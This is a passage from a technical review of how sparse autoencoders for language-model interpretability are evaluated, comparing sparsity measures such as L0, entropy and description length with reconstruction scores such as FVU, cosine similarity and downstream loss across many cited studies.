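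Entropy gives more weight to a long tail of weak latents than the effective count does, so the two can rank codes in opposite orders. Suppose one code has one latent at 10 and twenty at 0.25, and another has three latents at 5. Both have an L1 of 15. The first code is sparser by effective count (2.2 versus 3), but the second is sparser by entropy (1.6 versus 2.4 bits) and by L0 (3 versus 21). Whether the first code should count as sparser depends on whether its twenty weak latents mean anything.

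Hoyer's measure rescales L1/L2 to run from 0, when all latents are equally active, to 1, when only one is active. It meets five of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, meets all six, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. But both measures are awkward for SAEs because nearly all latents are zero on any input. At a width of 16,384, the Gini index is 0.9998 for the even code and 0.9999 for the uneven one.

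One of the criteria, that adding zeros to a code makes it sparser, also has an odd consequence for SAEs. A researcher could raise a dictionary's Hoyer score by adding latents that are never active, even though L0, the effective count and entropy would stay the same. For example, a code with 32 equal active latents has a Hoyer score of 0.963 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.995 in one of 1,048,576.

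### Description length

A measure can also penalize extra width. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures how many bits it takes to communicate an activation using an SAE. The sender encodes the activation and transmits the latent values, and the receiver uses the decoder to approximately reconstruct the activation. The sender also has to transmit the decoder, but only once, so in a large dataset it adds a negligible number of bits per activation.

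For each active latent, the sender has to give its value and say which latent it is. If a value takes *B* bits and the dictionary has *D* latents, the description length (DL) is at most roughly

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This formula overstates the cost of naming the latents, because their order doesn't matter. The sender only has to specify which set is active, and the number of possible sets determines how many bits that takes:

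$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{32} \approx 330 \qquad \log_2\binom{1{,}048{,}576}{32} \approx 522$$

Naming 32 active latents therefore takes 192 more bits in the wider dictionary, although L0 is 32 in both. If each active latent's value takes 7 bits, the total is about 554 bits for the narrower dictionary and 746 for the wider one. To match the narrower dictionary's description length, the wider one could use at most 23 active latents. On a plot of L0 against error, it would tie with the narrower dictionary if it reached the same error with 32.

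Description length also depends on how often each latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues round each latent's values, measure how often it takes each one, and add up the entropies of all the latents. Recording whether a latent is on or off takes 1 bit per token if it is active on half of all tokens. For five hundred latents that are each active on one token in a thousand, it takes 5.7 bits per token in total. Both cases add 0.5 to L0, so description length penalizes dense latents less than L0 does.

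A short code can still be hard to interpret, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each latent separately and add the explanations together. A linear decoder meets this condition because each latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction.

The paper illustrates the method with an SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents, 65 of which are active on an average token. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation entries directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives about 2,006, which is 1,999 to identify the latent plus 7 for its value. The published figure appears to multiply these two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE's code is still the shortest, though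 it has the advantage of being approximate, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

Splitting features can also lower L0 while increasing description length. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. If it instead has separate latents for A alone, B alone and both together, at most one is active at a time and L0 falls to 0.19. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this kind of splitting always lowers L0. But the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so the two original latents are better by that measure. If A and B still each occur on 10% of inputs but occur together on 8%, splitting reduces the description length from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so the three latents are better.

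Similar reasoning applies to categories within categories. All birds are animals, so an SAE can have one latent for birds and another for other animals, with only one active at a time. It can instead have one latent for animals and a second that is active only when the animal is a bird. The second arrangement has a higher L0 but a shorter description, because the sender reports whether the bird latent is active only when the animal latent is. The saving may be small. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of these are birds, the description length falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits.

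Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values, kept those with a squared error of about 0.015, and rounded latent values to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error. They then chose the SAE with the shortest description.

The SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues chose had a moderate width and L0, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Narrower SAEs with higher L0 had latents for small fragments, while wider SAEs with lower L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured these wider SAEs. This supports the method, but they judged the latents by eye. Strokes are also an unusually obvious answer for handwritten digits, and nobody knows what the equivalent is in a language model's activations.

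In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because it requires the candidates to reconstruct activations about equally well. At a fixed width, an SAE with 20 active latents normally has a shorter description but a higher error than one with 40. The formula doesn't include the error, so it can't determine whether the shorter description justifies it. The MNIST experiment avoided this problem by varying width and L0 together and comparing only SAEs with similar errors. That takes many training runs, and someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

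Description length converts a dictionary's width and L0 into bits, so the two can be compared on one scale. It doesn't convert reconstruction error, so it leaves open how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter description.

### Why L0 is still the default

Hurley and Rickard call L0 "completely inappropriate" for noisy data, because noise makes nearly every coefficient slightly different from zero. This criticism applies less to SAEs, whose encoders set low scores to exactly zero. That keeps L0 below the width of the dictionary, although weak activations remain a problem.

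L0 is also easier to interpret than the alternatives. An L0 of 50 means that someone explaining a typical token has about 50 latents to read, however strongly each one activates. L0 has no constant to choose and doesn't depend on the length of the decoder directions, and researchers can set it directly in TopK SAEs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it the most direct measure of sparsity.

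L0 also has the advantage of being established. Karvonen and colleagues recommend in *SAEBench* that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train several with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Scores on many of their tests are strongly correlated with sparsity, so a difference in L0 could be mistaken for an improvement in method. A researcher who reported only effective counts could not compare their results with most published SAEs.

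Recent work still uses L0 for similar reasons. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations with an average of 34 features active at a time, and compares that number with each SAE's L0. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) adjusts eight kinds of SAE for an Othello model to an L0 near 219 before comparing them, because their default settings gave values from 32.5 to 1,808. Even *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), which treats SAEs as a communication system, measures the size of a message by the number of active latents instead of in bits.

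*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* argues that one dictionary can provide several different explanations of the same activation with the same L0 and squared error, and suggests using description length to choose between them. In a study of more than 600 SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how often each latent is active, its total activation, and how much it contributes to individual inputs. It compares architectures by how many of their latents are redundant, but this doesn't show whether their order on the plot would change if the horizontal axis accounted for size.

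## How squared error becomes a fraction of variance explained

The reconstruction axis of the plot starts from the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. Averaging that distance over tokens gives the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

Some software also divides by the number of entries in an activation, which makes the figure 768 times smaller for GPT-2 small.

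MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in length and the SAE's output doubles with it, MSE quadruples, although the SAE is no worse. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who trained the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Gemma 2 models, note that activation lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer.

Raw error can therefore be misleading even for SAEs trained the same way. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of several language models. Their figures imply an MSE of about 570 for GPT-2 and 380 for Pythia-1.4B. But GPT-2's activations vary more, and its SAE left a smaller share of the variance unexplained (0.44% against 0.86%).

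That share is the FVU. With $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ as the mean activation, the FVU and its complement, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), are

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2} \qquad \text{FVE} = 1-\text{FVU}$$

The denominator is the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the entries. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than guessing the mean. Some papers call the same ratio normalised MSE. *FineScope* (2025) uses a version of it as the training loss, to make errors comparable across layers.

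If several SAEs reconstruct the same tokens at the same layer, FVU has the same denominator for all of them, so it ranks them identically to MSE. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because the papers often compute them differently.

### What the score is relative to

The average squared length of an activation splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 = \|\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

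Suppose the squared length of the mean is 90, the variance is 10 and the MSE is 2. A baseline that predicts zero gives a denominator of 100 and a score of 98%, while a baseline that predicts the mean gives a denominator of 10 and a score of 80%. An SAE with no active latents, whose decoder offset equals the mean activation, would score 90% against zero and 0% against the mean. Only the second score shows that this SAE has learned nothing about how activations differ.

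Papers that use the mean also differ in which mean they use. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training data, *FineScope* uses the mean of each batch, and Lieberum and colleagues refer to the mean of the dataset. If the test text differs from the training text, using the training mean adds the squared distance between the two means to the denominator, which raises the FVE. Using a batch mean lowers the FVE, because the mean is fitted to the same tokens it is compared with. For independent tokens, this shrinks the expected denominator by a fraction 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of tokens in the batch, which is about 3% for 32 tokens and negligible for 4,096. The effect could be larger if a batch comes from one document, since its tokens probably differ from the dataset mean in similar ways.

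### Squared error or the variance of the error

The numerator has a similar ambiguity. Let **r** be the residual, **x** minus its reconstruction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 + \sum_j \text{Var}(r_j)$$

where *j* runs over the entries of the activation. The first term on the right is a constant offset, an error that the SAE makes in the same direction on every token. Squared error includes it, but the variance of the residual doesn't.

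*Aligned Training* uses squared error, so a constant offset in the reconstruction lowers its score. *From States to Dynamics* divides the summed variances of the residual's entries by the summed variances of the activation's entries, so an offset has no effect. If the variance is 10 and the MSE is 2, of which 0.5 comes from an offset, the FVE is 80% by the first formula (1 − 2/10) and 85% by the second (1 − 1.5/10).

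*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) also uses the variance of the residual, but reverses the labels. It defines the fraction of variance explained as Var(**x** − **x̂**)/Var(**x**), which is actually the unexplained fraction, and describes one minus this ratio as unexplained variance, for which lower is better. Someone who implemented the definition as written would rank the SAEs in reverse order.

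The offset should usually be small on data like the training data, because training on squared error pushes an SAE to remove any constant error by adjusting its decoder bias. The two formulas are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar text, or when someone raises an SAE's activation threshold after training. This switches off some latents and removes their average contribution from the reconstruction.

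### One ratio or an average of many

The formulas so far add up the squared errors and squared deviations over all tokens before dividing. We could instead compute a ratio for each token and average the ratios. For example, one token might have a squared deviation from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 1, and another a squared deviation of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the sums gives an FVU of 1.5/101, so the FVE is 98.5%. Averaging the two ratios, 1% and 50%, gives an FVU of 25.5%, so the FVE is 74.5%.

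A ratio of sums gives more weight to tokens far from the mean, while an average of ratios gives every token the same weight. The average can be unstable because a token very close to the mean has a tiny denominator and so may have a very large ratio.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) divides the variance of each residual by the variance of the corresponding embedding, then averages the ratios. It appears to take each variance across the entries of a single vector, which would make the baseline a vector with the same number in every entry rather than the mean of the dataset. This choice may matter less than it would for raw activations, because the paper centres and normalises its embeddings first. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead takes the variance of each entry over all scored tokens and sums over entries before dividing. *Size Doesn't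 Matter* (2026) describes its FVE as "computed per token and aggregated", which could fit either procedure.

| Work | Numerator | Denominator | When it divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligned Training* | squared error | squared distance from the mean | after averaging over tokens |
| *From States to Dynamics* | variance of the residual | variance of the activation | after summing over entries |
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | variance of the residual | variance of the activation | after summing over entries |
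| Yao and colleagues | variance of the residual | variance of the activation | not specified |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | variance within each residual | variance within each embedding | separately for each embedding |

### Preprocessing

Many researchers rescale activations before training, and some kinds of rescaling don't change the FVU. Lieberum and colleagues divide all the activations at a site by one constant, which cancels because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Subtracting a fixed vector from every activation also leaves the FVU unchanged, as long as the baseline is the mean.

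Rescaling each token separately changes the score. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's entries from it, divide the result by its length, and measure error on these rescaled activations. Every activation then has length one, so a token with a very long activation counts about as much as any other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a normalised MSE of 0.129 on activations centred and scaled to unit length. Neither paper's figures are directly comparable with an FVU on raw activations.

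A researcher can undo the rescaling and measure error in the original units, but this requires storing the numbers that the rescaling removed. For preprocessing like that of Gao and colleagues, Delisle and Tan count two extra numbers per token, the vector's length and the average of its entries, which L0 doesn't include. In the original units, this preprocessing slightly lowered the FVU for Gemma-2-2B (from 0.0440 to 0.0434) but raised it by nearly half for Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.00040 to 0.00059).

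### Tokens with very long activations

Rescaling each token matters so much because a few activations can be far longer than the rest. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries on a small number of tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tokens are often also attention sinks, which draw a lot of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. It also reports that massive activations produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and act much like fixed parameters of the model.

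In the Othello model of *From States to Dynamics*, the activation at the first position has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at other positions. Its squared length is about 170 times as large, so in a context of 59 moves, the first position accounts for about three-quarters of the total squared length.

An invented example shows the effect on FVE. Suppose that 999 tokens each have a squared deviation of 1 and an error of 0.3, and that one token has a squared deviation of 9,001 and an error of 9. Keeping the baseline fixed, the FVE is

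$$1-\frac{999\times 0.3+9}{999+9{,}001} = 1-\frac{308.7}{10{,}000} \approx 96.9\%$$

Without the long activation, the fraction of variance explained is 70%. That one token's activation makes up 90% of the total variance, and the SAE reconstructs 99.9% of its deviation from the mean.

Delisle and Tan found differences of this size in Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models. They measured the FVU of SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base both on all tokens and after excluding activations longer than five times the median length.

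| Layer | Active latents (*k*) | FVU, all tokens | FVU, without the longest 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

On all tokens, the SAEs at layer 30 look excellent and those at layer 7 look worse than guessing the mean. Without the longest activations, the layer 7 SAEs have the lowest FVU at each *k*. Within layer 7, using 100 latents instead of 50 appears to make reconstruction worse on all tokens but improves it once the longest activations are excluded, so including them would reverse the slope of the trade-off curve.

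The Qwen Scope developers excluded extremely long activations from training, which probably explains the failure at layer 7. They didn't specify the cutoff, but the choice can matter. At layer 30, cutoffs of five and ten times the median both removed 0.82% of tokens, while a cutoff of twenty times removed almost none and left the FVU at 0.07.

Delisle and Tan also tested this kind of exclusion directly by training one GPT-2 SAE on all tokens and another without the longest activations. On tokens below the cutoff, the second SAE was slightly better, with an FVU of 0.0930 compared with 0.0944. But on all tokens, the second SAE's FVU was 3.53, about 800 times the first's.

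Context length also affects the score, partly because it determines how common first positions are. A publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVE of 97.6% on 128-token contexts, 93.7% on 512-token contexts and 88.1% on 2,049-token contexts, which also joined several texts together. Excluding the first position lowered the 128-token score only to 96.0%, so first positions don't explain the whole difference.

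The choice of positions can instead lower the fraction of variance explained. Yao and colleagues train and test mainly on the last token of each context, so those scores exclude the first position. Last tokens may also be unusually hard to reconstruct, since Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction gets worse later in the context.

Image models have the same problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports FVU separately for all image tokens and for outliers with very long activations. For the base version of DINOv2, FVU was 0.039 on all tokens and 0.001 on outliers. The ratio between the two was much smaller for the small version of DeiT3 (0.123 and 0.081), so no standard correction would make scores comparable across models.

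### When one direction holds most of the variance

Massive activations tend to point in nearly the same direction, which can then account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan identify it as the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. Let *w* be its share of the variance. The overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

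Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. The FVU outside PC1 was therefore about 1/(1 − *w*) times the overall FVU. For GPT-2, *w* was 96.85% and the factor was about 32, so the overall FVU of 0.44% corresponded to 14% outside PC1.

Qwen-2.5-7B is an extreme case, with *w* at 99.89%. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Of the nine models compared, it scored best on total variance and worst on variance outside PC1. FVU mostly reflected how much of each model's variance lay in one direction, although it is meant to make models comparable by removing differences of scale.

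Comparisons within one model are safer, but a dominant direction can make large improvements look tiny. Delisle and Tan trained another set of SAEs on activations without PC1 and added PC1 back to the output. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 33% to 22%, but the overall FVE rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%, a difference too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

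The two scores can rank SAEs differently. Whitening rescales activations so that different directions have similar variance, which gives PC1 much less weight in training. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the FVU outside PC1 by 39% but multiplied the overall FVU by 2.4, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less precisely.

Leaving out the first position removes the dominant direction in some models but not others. In 128-token contexts, it lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounted for 99.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell only from 77% to 67%. It dropped to 15% when Delisle and Tan also left out special tokens.

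Many released SAEs are less affected. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of the FVU outside PC1 to the overall FVU for several public collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Preprocessing explains part of the difference. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio was 1.03 on the normalised activations that Gao and colleagues use and 10.9 on raw ones.

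The FVU outside PC1 shouldn't replace the overall FVU. The model uses PC1 for its attention sinks, so an SAE that reconstructed PC1 badly could do serious damage without raising the FVU outside it. Long activations can also distort the FVU outside PC1. For the Qwen Scope SAE at layer 7 with *k* = 50, it was 178 on all tokens and 0.25 after excluding the 0.8% with the longest activations. Reporting both scores, with the value of *w*, would let readers see where the error lies.

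### What to report with an FVE

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports FVU carefully, measuring it on the first 65,536 activations of a specified sample and again on 1,048,576 activations drawn after training. Over eight training runs, the lowest FVU on the second sample at layer 3 was 0.1128 and the highest was 0.1131. At layer 4, the lowest was 0.1543 and the highest was 0.1559. The score can evidently be very stable from run to run when the procedure is fixed, so differences in procedure may easily affect it more than differences between SAEs do.

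To reproduce an FVE, another researcher needs to know:

- the model, the layer and the exact site within the layer
- the text, the context length and the number of tokens
- whether the sample includes first positions, special tokens and padding, and any cutoff on activation length, with the share of tokens it removes
- any preprocessing, and whether the error is in the original or the rescaled units
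- the formula, including whether the numerator is squared error or the variance of the residual, which data supply the baseline mean, and whether division comes before or after averaging
- the rule that selects active latents during evaluation, and the resulting L0, since FVEs are only comparable at similar L0

Publishing the quantities behind the percentage would help too. In the earlier example, these are an MSE of 2 (with 0.5 from a constant offset), a variance of 10 and a squared mean of 90. From these, a reader can work out that the FVE is 98% against zero, 80% against the mean, and 85% if the numerator is the variance of the residual. A reader who wants averages of per-token ratios or scores on rescaled activations still has to run the SAE again.

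## What squared error and explained variance miss

An FVE of 90% means that an SAE has lost 10% of the variance, but it doesn't show which directions the loss is in. Researchers use SAEs to find the information a language model uses, and some of that information may lie in directions that contribute very little to the variance.

### Variance and usefulness

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with means of zero and variances of 9 and 1. The total variance is 10, so any reconstruction with an MSE of 1 has an FVE of 90%. SAE A might lose a ninth of the first coordinate's variance and reproduce the second coordinate perfectly. SAE B might reproduce the first perfectly and output zero for the second on every token. Both have an FVE of 90%, but SAE B has erased the second coordinate, and no later analysis of its reconstructions can recover it.

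The weighted average that splits FVU between PC1 and the rest extends to any full set of directions at right angles, with *wⱼ* as direction *j*'s share of the variance:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{FVU}_j$$

Losing a direction with 1% of the variance lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by one percentage point, whether or not the network depends on that direction.

An SAE with a limited number of latents reduces its error most by representing strong and common features first. If features don't overlap, leaving out one that has a value of 10 on one token in a thousand adds about 0.1 to the MSE. Leaving out one with a value of 1 on a tenth of tokens adds the same amount, but leaving out one with a value of 1 on one token in a thousand adds only 0.001.

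Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a feature's effect on squared error may be only weakly related to its importance for the network's output. They accept that this wouldn't matter if the network used a small, fixed set of features, because an SAE with enough latents would find them all. But wider SAEs often split a feature into more specific ones, so extra latents may represent fine distinctions in the data while useful features are still missing. They also describe a direction in GPT-2 small that an ordinary SAE represented faithfully even though the direction had little functional importance.

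### Equal error, different readouts

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies what this means for linear readouts. A linear readout predicts some quantity, such as whether a text is in French, from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then measures the squared difference between their predictions, called the distortion. Both readouts use ridge regression, which minimises the average squared prediction error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. (This λ has nothing to do with the sparsity coefficient.)

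Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for every positive λ, two reconstructions of the same activations can have equal L0, squared error and average distortion, yet each preserves some readout better than the other does.

The proof uses only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary with the same two directions. One latent is active on each activation. The first reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0) and reproduces the second exactly. The second reconstruction reproduces the first activation exactly and changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have an L0 of 1 and a total squared error of 0.25.

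Suppose λ is 0.5 and the target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. A readout fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first activation, because the penalty on its weights keeps it from reaching 1. A readout fitted to the first reconstruction predicts 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, so the distortion is 0.037. A readout fitted to the second reconstruction still predicts 0.5, so there is no distortion. If we swap the target's two values, only the second reconstruction distorts the readout.

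The example depends on the ridge penalty. Without it, a smaller weight in the refitted readout could undo the stretching completely. The proposition also shows only that such pairs exist, not how much two trained SAEs with the same L0 and error would differ.

Deshpande trained decoder-preserving SAEs, which minimise squared error plus a penalty on distortion averaged over random targets. The loss still needs squared error because the language model's later layers are fixed and, unlike a readout, cannot be refitted to a rotated copy of the activations.

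The main experiment used activations from GPT-2 small after block 8. The SAEs had 16,384 latents, and BatchTopK kept an average of 32 active per token during training. Deshpande first used shorter runs to find the smallest weight for the new penalty that reduced distortion by at least 10% while keeping the normalised MSE within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens, with one ordinary and one decoder-preserving SAE in each pair.

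| Measurement | Decoder-preserving SAE compared with ordinary SAE |
|---|---|
| Readout distortion | 10.6 to 11.4% lower |
| Normalised MSE | 0.06 to 0.31% lower |
| L0 | 30.5 to 30.8, compared with 31.0 to 31.3 |
| KL divergence on ordinary text | 1.0 to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy on a name-prediction task | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |

On a plot of L0 against error, the two SAEs in each pair would be at almost the same point, although the decoder-preserving one distorts readouts about 11% less. It was clearly better on 67 to 69% of the 4,096 random targets for each group of tokens, while the ordinary SAE was clearly better on 9 to 10%.

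The last two rows of the table show what happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation inside GPT-2. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values, improved slightly, but the model became worse at choosing the right name in sentences that mention two people. Better readouts therefore didn't make the model behave more faithfully on every task. They also didn't make individual latents more useful in one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, where classifiers limited to five latents were slightly worse at detecting known concepts with the decoder-preserving SAE.

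All of the GPT-2 results come from one layer and three training runs. With a weight eight times as large, the reduction in distortion was larger, at about 24%, but normalised MSE rose by about 7%.

A simpler problem shows how the new penalty treats low-variance directions. Suppose that a reconstruction can keep a fixed number of directions and must drop the rest, with no requirement of sparsity. Dropping a direction with variance *v* adds *v* to the MSE, but it adds only

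$$\left(\frac{v}{v+\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the readout distortion, which can never exceed 1. With λ = 1, the costs of dropping the two coordinates in the earlier example change from 9 and 1 to 0.81 and 0.25. The gap is much smaller, but the first coordinate is still the one to keep. The order reverses only if we give readouts that depend on the second coordinate more than 3.24 times as much weight.

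Deshpande tested this kind of weighting on synthetic data in which some weak features lay in a subspace that the training loss was designed to protect. The median distortion for readouts of those features fell from 0.176 to 0.133, and distortion fell in all ten runs. The median normalised MSE was 0.067, compared with 0.069 for ordinary SAEs, so protecting the weak features did not visibly increase the error. But someone had to specify the subspace in advance, and for a real language model nobody knows which directions to choose.

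### Length and direction

Squared error also combines two kinds of mistake. A reconstruction can have the wrong length, the wrong direction, or both. Cosine similarity measures direction alone:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2}$$

It is 1 if the activation and its reconstruction point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If *r* is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation, the squared error relative to the activation's squared length is

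$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2} = (1-r)^2 + 2r(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term is zero when the length is right, and the second is zero when the direction is right.

Suppose that activations have a mean of zero and that an SAE gets every direction right but makes every reconstruction 20% too short. Then *r* is 0.8, the cosine similarity is 1, and the SAE loses 4% of the variance. Another SAE might also lose 4% of the variance by getting every length right but having a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is an angle of about 11 degrees. Multiplying the first SAE's output by 1.25 would fix it, but rescaling would barely help the second. This difference matters for SAEs that suffer from shrinkage.

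Errors in length may also do less harm to the language model. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, set the length of each activation in GPT-2 small to that of its reconstruction but kept the activation's original direction. The model's predictions hardly changed, probably because GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard size before each layer processes them.

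Training on squared error alone favours reconstructions that are somewhat too short, so a short reconstruction isn't necessarily a sign of an L1 penalty. If an SAE can't match an activation's direction exactly, the length that minimises squared error is the activation's length multiplied by its cosine similarity with the reconstruction. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, a full-length reconstruction has a relative squared error of 20%, while one that is 10% shorter has 19%.

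Cosine similarity is unaffected by errors in the reconstruction's length, even when they vary from token to token and no single scaling factor could correct them. It is also sensitive to the mean activation. In the earlier example, where the mean has a squared length of 90 and the variance is 10, the SAE that always outputs the mean has a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

Cosine similarity can also miss small but useful directions. If an SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 1) as (3, 0), it erases the second coordinate, but the cosine similarity is still 0.95. Delisle and Tan point to earlier work in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between a language model's representations of words. Cosine similarity can show what kind of error an SAE makes, but like squared error, it is influenced more by large coordinates than by small ones.

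### Reconstruction error and downstream loss

Measuring downstream loss is a more direct way to find out whether the missing variance matters. Gao and colleagues did this for SAEs of different widths with the same L0. They found a clean power law between MSE and downstream loss, and KL divergence also followed a power law. For SAEs trained in the same way at the same L0, MSE is therefore a good guide to how much the reconstructions disturb the model.

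The power law relating downstream loss to MSE did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed *k* after training. Raising *k* too far harmed downstream loss less than it harmed MSE. The power law also differed between training methods. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than other SAEs with the same MSE, so two SAEs at the same point on a plot of L0 against MSE may differ in how well the language model works with their reconstructions.

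Comparisons between language models are even less reliable. Among the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained with 64 active latents, the one for Gemma-2-9B had an FVU of 6.7% and a downstream loss of 0.08 nats per token, while the one for Pythia-6.9B had an FVU of 1.3% and a downstream loss of 0.24. The Gemma SAE therefore had about five times the FVU but a third of the downstream loss. Even within one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, training without PC1 and adding it back afterwards reduced downstream loss by 44% but barely changed the FVE.

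Braun and colleagues removed squared error from the training loss. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 small to keep the model's output probabilities close to the originals, with an L1 penalty for sparsity. At the same L0, these end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the downstream loss that ordinary SAEs caused. At a downstream loss of about 0.145, an ordinary SAE had 69 active latents per token and an end-to-end SAE had 28. A plot of L0 against MSE would rank the ordinary SAEs higher, because the end-to-end SAEs reconstructed activations much worse.

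The reversal doesn't prove that the end-to-end SAEs are better, because their reconstructions led to larger errors in the activations of later layers. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different computation. Braun and colleagues trained a third kind of SAE with an added penalty on errors in later layers. It had 37 active latents and a downstream loss of 0.125, and its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE.

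Downstream loss can also be as hard to interpret as FVE. Some researchers report the fraction of loss recovered, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this measure. But setting activations to zero increases the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

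Researchers usually measure MSE and downstream loss on one SAE at a time, with all its latents in place. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs after removing a part of the activations that a linear formula can predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effect of removing several latents together equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. Across six SAEs, reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how close the two were.

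SAE errors are structured. Gurnee found that errors in GPT-2's main layer-to-layer activations changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. But Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) found that most of this gap disappeared when the random errors varied in the same directions as real activations, although the result differed between layers. SAE errors may therefore be harmful mainly because they lie in directions the model uses, as real activations do.

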